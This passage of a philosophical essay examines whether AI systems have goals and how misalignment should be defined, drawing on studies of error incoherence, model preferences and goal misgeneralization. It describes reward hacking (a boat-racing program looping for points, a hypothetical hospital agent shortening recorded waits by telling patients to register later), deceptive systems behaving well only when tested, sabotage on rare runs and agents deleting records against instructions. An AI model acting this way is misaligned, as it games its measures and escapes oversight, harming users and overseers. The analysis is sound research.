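| Block the corridor | It tries another route | It stops at the obstacle or keeps pushing |
| Move the dock to another room | It looks for the dock and goes there | It drives to the old place |
| Silence the bell | It still goes when its battery is low | It stays where it is |

Passing one of these tests isn't conclusive, because the robot may have a second habit of turning right when something is in its way. The more kinds of obstacle it gets round, and the less its makers could have foreseen them, the less plausible it is that it has a separate habit for each. Failing isn't conclusive either, because a robot with the goal of charging may be unable to see where the dock has gone. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues that deals with this problem by measuring what a system can do, then checking how fully it uses those abilities on a task. In 2025,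 Everitt's group reported that most of the language models they tested did not fully use their abilities.

Psychologists also test for a goal by making the outcome worthless. Christopher Adams (1982) trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made them ill after they ate the pellets elsewhere. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed the lever less afterwards, but rats that had earned 500 went on pressing. Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018) tried five times to produce habits in people through longer training but failed, so the effect of practice may not be general. Still, the rats show that long repetition can be a sign of habit rather than of a strong desire.

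Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an AI system to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put it elsewhere, the system often ignored it and ran to the end of the level. This is strong evidence that the system didn't have the goal of getting the coin, although that goal had predicted its behaviour well until then. But the system also found its way past obstacles in levels it had never seen, so it wasn't repeating a fixed series of movements. It may have had the goal of reaching the end, or a flexible habit of moving right. A level that ended on the left would help to tell these apart.

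We can apply the same tests to the triage program. If its goal were to agree with the staff, it should change its decisions after a move to a hospital where staff take women's symptoms seriously, once it could learn what they decide. The program as described keeps making the old decisions. We could also test it by removing a cue. If it misses women mainly because it gives little weight to nausea, deleting nausea from the form should narrow the gap between women and men. If the gap stayed the same, that could suggest a goal, but other symptoms that correlate with sex might equally be maintaining the gap.

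The result would be different if the engineers retrained the program on the old records with nausea removed. Retraining would make the program rely on other symptoms that predicted the staff's decisions, and would probably restore much of the gap. The training process therefore compensates for obstacles in a way that the finished program does not. Someone who saw the bias return after every attempt to remove it might think the program was defending a goal, when the engineers' retraining was putting the bias back.

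### Whether language models have desires and intentions

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (*Philosophy of AI*, 2026), Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They split this into whether the models represent the world and whether they are disposed to act. They think there is strong evidence that the models represent the world. One of their examples is Othello-GPT, where probes read the board with an error rate of only 1.7%.

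The evidence about action is weaker. On most theories, someone who desires something is disposed to act in ways that promote it, so Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough for goals to be their best explanation. Interpretationists, such as Dennett, attribute beliefs and desires where these make good sense of behaviour, while representationalists require suitable internal states. The way models play games suggests plans of the kind both groups look for, but Goldstein and Levinstein find the data inconclusive. They add that our concepts may not have been made for such systems, in which case there may be no definite answer.

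Stability is a harder test for chatbots than for the cleaning robot, because a new instruction can completely change what a chatbot appears to pursue. But people also take on tasks and drop them within a day. MacDermott and colleagues observe that we can fully appreciate the goal-directedness of a system that takes instructions only if we include the instruction in what we measure. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to find the cheapest train to Leeds. If one website is down, the agent tries another, and if the fares change, it searches again. This would be good evidence that the agent has a goal for the length of the task, even if it would have looked for the most expensive train had the user asked for that. It wouldn't show that the model has a goal of its own that lasts from one conversation to the next, which is what people usually fear when they say that a model has acquired a goal.

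### Speaking of "goal-like" behaviour

Some people would avoid the question of whether a model has a goal by saying only that it shows goal-like behaviour. They would replace "the model decided to deceive the user" with "the model exhibited deception-like behaviour". The suffix marks doubt about where the pattern came from. A model can produce text that seems goal-directed without having formed a goal, perhaps because its training text is full of people pursuing goals. Defenders of the proposal add that the behaviour affects users in nearly the same way whether or not the model has a goal, and that safety measures have to deal with those effects.

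It is hard to say when we may drop the suffix "-like". If it applies whenever a pattern originated elsewhere, then a pocket calculator, which follows its designers' method, exhibits only "calculation-like behaviour", and perhaps so does a child who learned arithmetic at school, but nobody describes a calculator that way. A revised rule keeps the suffix until someone has proved that the system has the relevant capacity. This works better for the calculator, but it holds machines to a higher standard than animals, whose goals we accept on evidence short of proof.

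The term "goal-like" is useful for reporting a pattern before anyone has tested it. A goal and a habit may cause the same harm, and not every definition of misalignment requires a goal, but the right response can differ. The term describes both the robot that has the goal of charging and the robot that only follows the bell. An office manager who needs to keep the robot out of the corridor has to know which one it is, because silencing the bell would be enough for the second robot, while the first would still set off when its battery ran low.

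## How consistent the failures of language models are

A system that competently pursued the wrong goal would probably fail in much the same way each time, while a confused system might fail differently on every attempt. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), whose research began in an Anthropic fellowship programme, use this contrast to ask how more capable AI systems will fail. Many people who worry about misalignment imagine a system that steadily pursues a goal nobody intended. Hägele and colleagues consider the alternative that more capable systems will be a "hot mess", taking actions that don't serve any goal.

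The idea comes from a small survey published in 2023 by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the 2026 paper. Four people drew up a list of 60 AI models, organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and six more ranked it by coherence, meaning how well a single consistent set of goals would explain each one's behaviour. The entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. These rankings are only the opinions of eleven people, so the 2026 paper measures the behaviour of AI models directly.

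### Error-incoherence

Hägele and colleagues split the error in a model's repeated answers to the same question into squared bias and variance. They then calculate the share of the error that is variance:

error-incoherence = total variance over all questions ÷ total error over all questions

The measure is 0 if the model never departs from its average behaviour on a question, so that all of its error is consistent, and 1 if none of its error is consistent.

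For multiple-choice questions, one of their measures of error is the Brier score. It compares the probabilities a model gives to the options with the ideal answer, which gives 1 to the right option and 0 to the others, and adds up the squared differences. A model that simply names a wrong option has an error of 2, because it is off by 1 on the option it chose and by 1 on the option it should have chosen. Three invented models are each right 40% of the time on questions with four options:

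| How the model answers | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on 40% of the questions, always gives the same wrong answer on the rest | 1.20 | 0 | 0 |
| On every question, right 40% of the time, otherwise picks one particular wrong option | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| On every question, right 40% of the time, otherwise picks any wrong option equally often | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.6 |

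All three have an average error of 1.2, so accuracy alone would not distinguish them. The paper's main results use a similar measure based on logarithms, and Hägele and colleagues report that the Brier score shows the same patterns.

A model can be biased in this sense without preferring a wrong answer. A model that guesses at random among four options has an error-incoherence of only 0.5, because its average answer, which gives 25% to each option, is still far from the ideal answer.

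### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

For their main experiments in the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and the Qwen3 family of open models, which come in different sizes. The results therefore don't cover the strongest current systems. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU) and repairs to real software (SWE-bench), where automatic tests check the code. Another set of questions covered AI safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and took three answers with each, so the variance comes partly from the prompt and partly from random token sampling.

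Error-incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer, and on software repairs that took more actions. On GPQA, the trend with reasoning length was nearly identical for Qwen3 models of every size, although the larger ones were more accurate. Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected, but this is an extreme example that the paper chose for its high variance.

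Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the trend. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split attempts at the same question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy.

This still doesn't show that reasoning for longer makes a model inconsistent. Critics pointed out that a long argument may make a case for any of the options, while a short one may make only one or two look plausible. That would be true of the questions no matter who answered them. A model may also write more on attempts where it happens not to favor any one answer. Unusually long reasoning seems to be more a sign of inconsistent errors than a cause of them, since error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4 when Hägele and colleagues used the developers' settings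 to allow more reasoning.

### Larger models

The effect of model size on consistency depended on how hard the questions were. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on every group of MMLU questions. Their remaining errors were more consistent on the easy questions but, if anything, less consistent on the hardest, because bias fell faster with size there than variance did. Hägele and colleagues call the trend on the hardest questions noisy. Critics added that in Gemma 3, another family of models, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest.

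According to the paper's abstract, larger models are more incoherent than smaller ones "in several settings". Hägele and colleagues give a fairer summary in a revised blog post about the work, where they describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. The results still count against the assumption that a larger model's errors must be more consistent.

### Averaging several answers

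Inconsistent errors have a simple remedy. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to the number of answers in the group, as theory predicts for independent attempts:

variance of the average = variance of one answer ÷ number of answers

The second invented model in the table has a variance of 0.48. Averaging four of its answers would reduce this to 0.12, and averaging 32 would reduce it to 0.015. The squared bias would stay at 0.72, so error-incoherence would fall from 0.4 to 0.14 and then to 0.02.

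An agent can draft an email 32 times and combine the drafts, but it often can't average over actions in the world, such as deleting a file. Hägele and colleagues expect other ways of correcting errors along the way to have an effect similar to averaging, and suggest that larger reasoning budgets may help for this reason.

### A toy optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also wanted to know whether a model learns the right objective before it learns to pursue it reliably. They used a mathematical landscape with one lowest point, b:

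f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

Here x is a position given by four numbers, and the matrix A makes the slope much steeper in some directions than in others. A hand-written program produced 20,000 paths by moving downhill from random starting points in small steps of equal length. Transformers with 47,000 to 5 million weights learned to predict the program's next step, written as a string of digits. Each transformer then took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points.

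Larger transformers finished nearer the lowest point, and bias fell much faster with size than variance did. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the correct objective before they learned to make a long series of moves towards it.

This conclusion seems too strong. The transformers always chose the most probable digit, so each would repeat its path if it started from the same position. The variance must therefore come from differences between starting positions, unlike the variance in the other experiments. If those positions were spread evenly around the lowest point, a model that never moved would have little bias and high variance without having learned any objective, because its average final position would be the lowest point. A small transformer's bias might also reflect a lack of skill at predicting digits, and the training paths all led towards the correct target.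 The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a capable system would pursue a different goal.

### Two sources of bias

A consistent error can arise because the model departs from its training objective or because that objective differs from what people wanted. Hägele and colleagues write this as a sum:

bias = (average behaviour − training objective) + (training objective − intended objective)

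The hospital's triage program always gives the same output for the same form, so its error-incoherence is 0. It sends women with heart attacks home mainly because of the second term, the gap between agreeing with the staff and finding heart attacks. Training it more thoroughly on the same records would reduce the first term but would not change the second.

Hägele and colleagues believe the second term was not significant in the tasks they tested, where the questions had known answers and the software had tests. They worry that where the objective is faulty, this term will dominate as more capable models reduce the other sources of error, which would make the errors of better models more consistent. The paper therefore gives no reason to expect harm from badly chosen objectives to be inconsistent. Hägele and colleagues conclude that researchers should worry relatively more about such objectives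 and about reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how training scores it.

### Whether inconsistent errors are reassuring

The paper predicts that failures of advanced AI will often resemble industrial accidents and be less likely to involve the consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal. The blog post gives the hypothetical example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing the plant to melt down.

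Critics objected that error-incoherence measures the share of error that comes from variance, not the amount of error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence above 0.99, but it hardly ever goes wrong. A broken program that always prints the same answer has an error-incoherence of 0, and critics said a rock does too. The authors replied that the measure is undefined for a rock until someone gives it an objective, which is true but doesn't answer the objection about the broken program.

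Under the Brier score, if a model chooses between two options and is right with probability p, its error-incoherence on that question is exactly p. A model that is right 99% of the time therefore has an error-incoherence of 0.99. Suppose the wrong option is to sabotage the user's work. On the one run in a hundred where the model chooses that option, it might carry out the sabotage carefully from beginning to end. The measure would still count almost all the error as variance, because it compares separate runs and doesn't test whether the actions within one run serve a common purpose.

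The paper was revised in response to criticism and now states more clearly that it measures how errors divide into bias and variance, not how often errors occur or how consistent a model is when it succeeds. Its authors still think it would be good news if a powerful model's errors were mostly variance, since copies of the model would then be less likely to pursue the same unintended goal. This seems right, because a system that was very good at reaching its goals but had the wrong ones should usually fail consistently, so inconsistent failure is some evidence against that combination. But the evidence is weak if the tests offer little opportunity to pursue a hidden goal. For example, a deceptive system that behaved well whenever people tested it would add nothing to the measured bias.

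Another critic argued that "incoherence" combines failures with different causes. Suppose a user tells an agent at the start of a long task not to touch the customer records, and hours later it deletes some of them. The instruction may have lost its influence among thousands of later tokens, in which case repeating it just before the deletion should prevent the mistake. If the user never gave the instruction, the agent may have failed to check whether anyone needed the records, and prompting it to ask should help. If it deletes them even with the instruction and all the relevant facts in front of it, the problem may be how much weight it gives to the user's wishes. The critic predicted that most of the measured incoherence comes from information losing its influence, which would explain why incoherence grows with length. That is plausible, but the paper's measurements can't confirm it, because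 any of these failures could occur on every run or only on some.

### Coherent preferences

Most of these tests have correct answers, so they reveal little about what a model prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and fitted a model in which every outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x):

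P(x chosen over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

Φ converts the difference into a probability using the normal distribution. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and their variances add up to 1, the formula predicts that the model will choose x about 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, where the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If a model chose between each pair at random, a quarter of the triples would be cycles. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

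"Utility Engineering" calculates exchange rates between outcomes by fitting a curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, to the utility of N units of something, such as lives saved in a country. In an invented case, if a is 1 for both countries and b is 2.3 higher for the second, then one life in the second country has the same utility as about ten in the first. By this method, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones, and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The same model might deny any such preference if asked directly.

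Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models. Their results make it hard to dismiss the models' choices as random. But a consistent ranking of outcomes is weak evidence of a goal, because a model could produce that ranking by learning which outcomes people tend to describe as better. This explains the exchange rates less well, since few people would openly defend them, but the exchange rates also depend more heavily on the fitted curves.

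### Preferences that change with the context

According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), the coherence that Mazeika and colleagues found survived translation into seven languages, rephrasing and the addition of unrelated text. Trhlik and colleagues instead varied the task, asking five models to make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. They collected more than 1.2 million decisions.

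In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which had the more interesting culture. For 76.7% of country-trait pairs, the country's rank differed significantly between at least two contexts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and the small Llama 3.1 8B the least, so stability didn't increase with capability. In another experiment, with 50 outcomes like those of Mazeika and colleagues, the categories stayed in broadly the same order, but the median change in exchange rates was a factor of 2.47. Exchange rates are fragile because they depend exponentially on utilities. When a is 1, a shift of only 0.9 in the gap between two curves multiplies the rate by about 2.5.

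A different context may justify a different choice. Someone might recommend one restaurant for a business lunch and another for a birthday, and a model writing a video script may be choosing what its user would say. This explanation is less convincing for the relative value of lives, which shouldn't differ between an essay and a Reddit post.

Other studies have found that wording also matters, more for some models than for others. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested how often 30 models preferred long-term rewards in eight scenarios. Some shifted by more than 20 percentage points between scenarios, while others barely moved. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) reports that a prompt which favours the first option when models choose between names is likely to do the same for cities, so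 this kind of consistency comes from the prompt rather than from a preference for any name or city.

Some models answer a moral question the same way however it is worded, but others do not. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tested models on the footbridge dilemma, which asks whether to push one person to their death to save several others. Models without extended reasoning never gave the utilitarian answer under any wording. Reasoning models gave it 43–71% of the time when the prompt described the scenario, but an earlier study's wording had made the difference between the two groups look about ten times smaller. Surveys of models' cultural values have similar problems. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether such surveys measure a stable property of a model or only reflect how the survey was designed, and found that they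 need far more checks.

### One noisy ranking or several

A language model's inconsistent choices can have causes other than noise around a single ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven open models on jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. If a model had one ranking and added independent noise of the same kind to each item, its choices should satisfy a certain condition. For example, if it chose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. The models violated this condition more than such noise could explain, even with the wording and the order of the options held fixed.

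A mixture of rankings can produce this pattern. Suppose a model uses each of these a third of the time:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

If a model uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often, each ranking is consistent, but overall the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A two thirds of the time each. A mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did. Mazeika and colleagues found a very low rate of cycles. The results may differ partly because the models and items were different, and partly because the test here was stricter, since choices can fail it without forming a cycle.

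If Chawla and colleagues are right, variation between answers can hide several consistent tendencies, and error-incoherence would count the differences between those tendencies as variance. But the rankings may not be values, since Qwen 2.5 14B seemed to use about three rankings for the populations of American cities, which have only one correct order. Different shortcuts for guessing population could explain this just as well as different points of view. Chawla and colleagues say only that models behave as if they had several rankings, and make no claim about the mechanism.

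### Preferences that do not motivate

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether a model works harder for outcomes it prefers. They first repeated the choice experiments with seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices on average. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for an imaginary competition. Zhou and Ackerman told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won. In each pair of texts, one was written for an outcome in the top third of that model's own ranking and the other for an outcome in the bottom third. A panel of other models judged the texts without knowing which was which.

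The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), so the incentive had no clear effect. Texts written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of the time against texts written without one, so the models could have done better work. Offering to fund something plainly harmful made the work worse, and those texts won 40.5% of the time against texts with no promised outcome.

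The harmful causes mattered to the models, which suggests that they didn't ignore the incentive simply because they disbelieved in the sponsor. Training to avoid helping with harm could explain why those causes mattered. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a coherent ranking of outcomes is not evidence that those outcomes motivate the model in other settings. They also cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused. A ranking can therefore influence what a model recommends without motivating it to work harder.

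## Whether misalignment requires goals or reasoning

Someone might conclude from Zhou and Ackerman's competition that language models have no goals, and that nothing they do can therefore count as misalignment. A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. A system is misaligned only if it has the wrong goals.
2. Only a system that reasons has goals.
3. Language models only match patterns.
4. Matching patterns is not reasoning.
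5. So language models cannot be misaligned.

The conclusion follows from the premises. If models only match patterns, and matching patterns isn't reasoning, then they have no goals and therefore no wrong ones. By the same argument, the hospital's triage program wouldn't be misaligned, however many women it sent home. But the premises come from different people, some of whom would reject the conclusion.

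### Who holds the premises

Dung (2023) comes close to claiming that misalignment means having the wrong goals. In *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, he writes that a system is misaligned if it does not pursue the goals its designers want it to pursue. One objection is that many people use the word to describe conduct. OpenAI, for example, has other models review past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse and check whether ChatGPT did anything misaligned that might explain the change. They can do this without first establishing what ChatGPT's goals were.

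Sceptics can reply that this usage is loose. Dung says that he largely stipulated his definition, for scientific and ethical purposes, and that it need not fit everything people call misalignment. But if sceptics stipulate a meaning too, their conclusion holds only for that meaning, and wouldn't show that OpenAI is mistaken when it finds misaligned conduct in the wider sense.

Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024), in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, come closest to saying that only a reasoner has goals. They cite philosophers who think an agent needs intentions as well as goal-oriented behaviour, and they say language models can create the illusion of intentions and reasoning. One objection is that some systems, such as the one that learned to play CoinRun, pursue ends flexibly without any sign of deliberation. A sceptic can answer that such a system only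 behaves as if it had a goal, because a real goal requires an intention.

That answer creates a problem elsewhere in the argument. Dung uses "goal" in a thin sense taken from Dennett, which requires only that attributing the goal be useful. Chess programs have goals in this sense, and Dung thinks language models do too, whether or not they reason. The argument therefore seems convincing only if "goal" changes meaning partway through. In the thin sense, it is false that only reasoners have goals. Using the demanding sense throughout would avoid that problem, but Dung would then no longer support the claim that misalignment is a matter of goals, and the sceptic would need another reason to believe it.

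Khamassi and colleagues offer some evidence for the claim that models only match patterns. They gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot three questions that mentioned dignity, such as whether a policeman violated an Indian man's dignity by ordering him off a pavement in nineteenth-century South Africa. All three answered well. The researchers then tried four scenarios in which a human value was at stake but the question did not mention it. They recorded one success and two mixed results across the twelve combinations of chatbot and scenario.

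The failures show that these chatbots, which date from 2023 and early 2024, did not apply what they could recite. They could have reasoned poorly or not reasoned at all. People who know what dignity is can also fail to notice that a situation threatens it. Newer models' success with unfamiliar proofs is also hard to explain as recall. A sceptic could limit the claim to particular models or tasks, but would then have to limit the conclusion to them too.

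Floridi and colleagues would accept that a purely statistical process only imitates reasoning. Studdiford and Lupyan would object that people also solve many everyday problems by matching patterns. The sceptic can reply that people can also stop and check the result. Settling this dispute would only tell us whether models reason, so the sceptic would still need the two claims about goals.

Khamassi and colleagues do not draw the sceptic's conclusion themselves. They distinguish strong alignment, which requires a system to understand human values, reason about intentions and represent the effects of actions, from weak alignment, which requires none of these. A program could protect privacy in the weak sense by refusing to disclose any type of personal data on a list, without understanding why people care about privacy. If a system can be aligned without reasoning, it can presumably be misaligned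 without reasoning too. This program would be misaligned if it gave out home addresses even though they were on the list. A sceptic who denies this should also stop calling language models aligned.

### Definitions of misalignment

In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Paul Christiano said that a system is "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what people want it to do, and misaligned if it is not. This definition concerns motives rather than results, so a secretary who misreads the date and books the wrong train is still intent aligned, because she was trying to do what her employer wanted.

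The negative half of the definition could cover any system that isn't trying to do what people want, or only systems that are trying to do something else. On the first reading, stones are misaligned because they aren't trying to do anything. The sceptic's argument would then fail at once, since a language model without aims would be misaligned for the same reason. Christiano presumably means the second, since his example of a bad case is an AI that wants there to be a lot of paperclips when humanity wants to flourish. Dung's wording has the same ambiguity, and it seems fair to read it in the same way.

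Dung defines a system as aligned if its goals conform to what its designers want, that is, if they are happy for it to seek the states it seeks. By this definition, a system that faithfully serves a malicious designer is aligned, and Dung treats whose values AI should serve as a separate, ethical question. Good behaviour is not enough for alignment. Someone who does what you want only because you have threatened them does not share your goals, and people might similarly control a misaligned AI system without changing its goals.

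Other definitions concern behaviour. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) identifies three rival ideals in the literature. Under task reliability, a system is aligned if it does what we want, and misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent possible outputs in at least one respect. Under social judiciousness, it is misaligned if its outputs create or worsen undesirable trends in society, given where people use it. Under takeover avoidance, it is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the world, and this is the only one of the three definitions that clearly requires something like a goal.

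Some organisations use a narrower, behavioural definition of misalignment. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, notes that OpenAI and METR, which evaluates AI models, have recently classified unauthorised, deceptive or otherwise unintended behaviour as misalignment whether or not it causes harm.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats misalignment as a relation. He starts from the principal-agent problem in economics, which arises when one person, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent. An estate agent may want a quick sale while the owner wants a high price. An agent who shares the owner's aims may still do the wrong thing if one of them knows something that the other doesn't. LaCroix says that the same kind of problem can arise when people delegate tasks to AI, either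 because the system's objective differs from what they really want or because information is unequally distributed. He therefore describes misalignment along three axes:

- **Objectives:** how well the system's formal objective captures what the principal wants.
- **Information:** how far people can observe, understand and verify what the system does.
- **Principals:** whose interests count, among those who build or use the system and those it affects.

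LaCroix says that a system can be well aligned relative to its owner but badly aligned relative to the public. He also says that AI agents have no inherent values, only the objectives that people program into them. He therefore agrees with much of what motivates the sceptic, but still finds plenty of misalignment.

His account of information seems too generous in one respect. He says that a system with a perfectly specified objective may fail to be aligned because nobody can effectively monitor or verify its outputs. But an honest accountant whose books nobody can check is still honest. Her clients can't tell whether to trust her, but it seems clearer to call a system in her position unverified than misaligned.

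### The losing chess program

Dung distinguishes misalignment from lack of skill with the example of a rudimentary chess program. Its designer wants it to play well, but it loses even to mediocre opponents. Dung calls this a failure of capability because the program seems to be trying to win but isn't good enough.

A second, hypothetical program has a designer who also wants it to win, but who trains it by awarding points for captured pieces. It takes pieces greedily, leaves its king exposed and loses to the same opponents. The two programs might have identical records of wins and losses but would respond differently to improvement. If both could look further ahead, the first should win more games, while the second would find cleverer ways to capture pieces and might still lose to anyone who offers it a pawn as bait.

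Judged by task reliability, both programs are misaligned because neither plays as well as possible, whereas under Dung's definition only the second program is misaligned. His definition separates two faults that need different repairs, which is a good reason to want a distinction of this kind.

It is harder to tell which fault a system has in more realistic cases. Dung offers three tests and applies them to chatbots and to a program that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle, repeatedly crashing into a wall and another boat, which scored more points than racing.

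The first test is whether the desired behaviour is harder than what the system actually does. Dung points out that people can take part in a boat race and avoid offensive remarks more easily than they can match the systems' scores or fluency. This is persuasive for the boat, since taking part in the race is surely easier than finding the exact loop that earns the most points. But people are poor judges of what is easy for a machine. By the same standard, counting the letters in "strawberry" should be easy for a model that writes good essays, and it may not be, because of how the model receives the word.

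The second test is whether less capable systems behave better. A weaker program might never have found the loop and might have raced as intended. Dung's claim that misalignment must be the cause when a system behaves worse because it is more capable is too strong. A child who moves from "went" to "goed" does worse on this verb because she has learned more, but her aim is still correct English.

The third test, for language models, is whether small changes to the prompt improve the answer. If they do, Dung argues, the model already had the necessary knowledge and wasn't trying to use it. One of his examples is that GPT-3 did better at mathematics when the prompt told it to think step by step. But writing out steps also gives a model more computation, much as pencil and paper help a person do long division, so the improvement doesn't show that the model wasn't trying before. Another of his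 examples is telling a chatbot that it is an excellent writer. This gives it no new means of working anything out, so an improvement there is better evidence of unused ability.

### Whether the system could have done better

These tests share an idea that does not depend on what a system is trying to do. We can ask whether it could have done better with the abilities it already has. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's early programming model Codex, turned this into something that researchers could measure. It was unclear to what extent a model like Codex had intentions, so the paper proposed conditions that would be sufficient for misalignment without settling that question. Suppose a model produces output B when the user would prefer output A. The model is misaligned if

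- it is capable of producing A instead, and
- it is capable of telling situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

A model counts as capable of a behavior if researchers can elicit it by changing the prompt, fine-tuning the model on far less data than pretraining used, or applying another technique that draws on an ability the model already has.

The researchers gave Codex programming problems preceded by three solved examples. The examples were either correct or contained subtle bugs of the kind programmers often miss. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, so it was capable of better code than it was producing. The gap was larger in bigger models. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little.

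This is good evidence of unused ability, but the experiment left two gaps. The researchers assumed but did not show that they could easily train the model to recognise the instruction. The buggy examples might also have made the model perform worse because it lacked robustness, though the researchers thought this unlikely to matter much, since Codex had learned from a lot of poor code. Codex is long out of date, but the method does not depend on it.

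The method also applies to the triage program, which has no explicit aim. The hospital wants "admit" for women having a heart attack and "send home" for women who are well, so the question is whether the program can tell the two groups apart. Suppose it learned from 50,000 old records, and the engineers now retrain it briefly on 300 women whose eventual diagnosis they know. If the share of women's heart attacks it misses then falls from 30% to 12%, the form already held much of the information the program needed, and the program had been using it poorly. If the share falls only to 28%, the program probably could not have done much better, perhaps because the form has no box for jaw pain.

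The distinction between misalignment and lack of capability therefore doesn't require an explicit aim, but it is a matter of degree. If 300 records are enough to reveal an ability that was already there, it isn't clear whether 3,000 or 30,000 would reveal an ability or teach a new one. The definition of capability in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) has the same problem. The paper counts a model as capable of a task if people can tune it to do the task well quickly, compared with teaching it from scratch, and calls this definition provisional.

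A more serious weakness of the Codex conditions is that, read literally, they count a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high as misaligned. Its liquid rises and falls correctly, so it can distinguish the situations that call for different outputs. It is also capable of the right output, because moving the scale by two degrees would make every reading right. The conditions were meant for models that generate text or code, but the example still shows that unused ability is not enough to establish that a system is directed at anything.

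*Goal Misgeneralization* adds a helpful requirement. The system must have the abilities it needs for the intended goal, and its behaviour must also be consistent with some other goal. In one example, people wanted a model to work out arithmetical expressions while asking the user as little as possible, but the model behaved as if its goal were to ask questions first and then work out the answer. Since any behaviour is consistent with some goal, the requirement is useful only if the other goal lets us predict something we did not already know. "Capture pieces" meets this condition because it lets us predict how the second chess program will respond to a new opponent's bait, whereas "read two degrees high" only describes the thermometer's fault.

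### Three systems under each definition

Suppose the hospital also uses a planning agent to shorten patients' waits. The agent stores a target for the average recorded wait, predicts how each available action would change that average, and uses the predictions to choose an action. Clerks record each wait from the time the patient registers, so the agent sends messages asking patients to register later. This shortens the recorded waits even though patients actually wait longer.

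| A system is misaligned if… | Triage program | Thermometer that reads two degrees high | Waiting-time agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| it is trying to do something other than what people want | No, unless copying the staff counts as trying | No | Yes |
| it has goals, in the thin sense, that its designers do not want | Yes, if they wanted it to find heart attacks; no, if they wanted it to agree with the staff | No, since attributing a goal adds nothing | Yes |
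| its behaviour departs from what people intended | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| people delegate a task to it and its objective, their information or the choice of whom it serves is at fault | Yes, relative to the women | No, because it is not an AI agent | Yes, relative to the patients; perhaps not relative to a manager who only wants good figures |
| it does worse than its existing abilities allow | Yes, if brief retraining closes much of the gap | Yes, on a literal reading | Yes, if it can also find ways to shorten real waits |

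The agent is a fairly clear case of misalignment on almost any definition. Few people would call the thermometer misaligned, and a definition that includes it probably needs an exception for simple instruments. People disagree mainly about systems like the triage program, which training shaped towards a particular result but which may not represent that result or plan to bring it about.

The first two answers about the program depend on what counts as trying or as a goal. Dung says that the goals of a system trained on examples depend on the task its makers trained it to perform. This suggests that the program's goal is to agree with the staff, though someone could still say that it only copies them and has no goal.

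### What the label is used for

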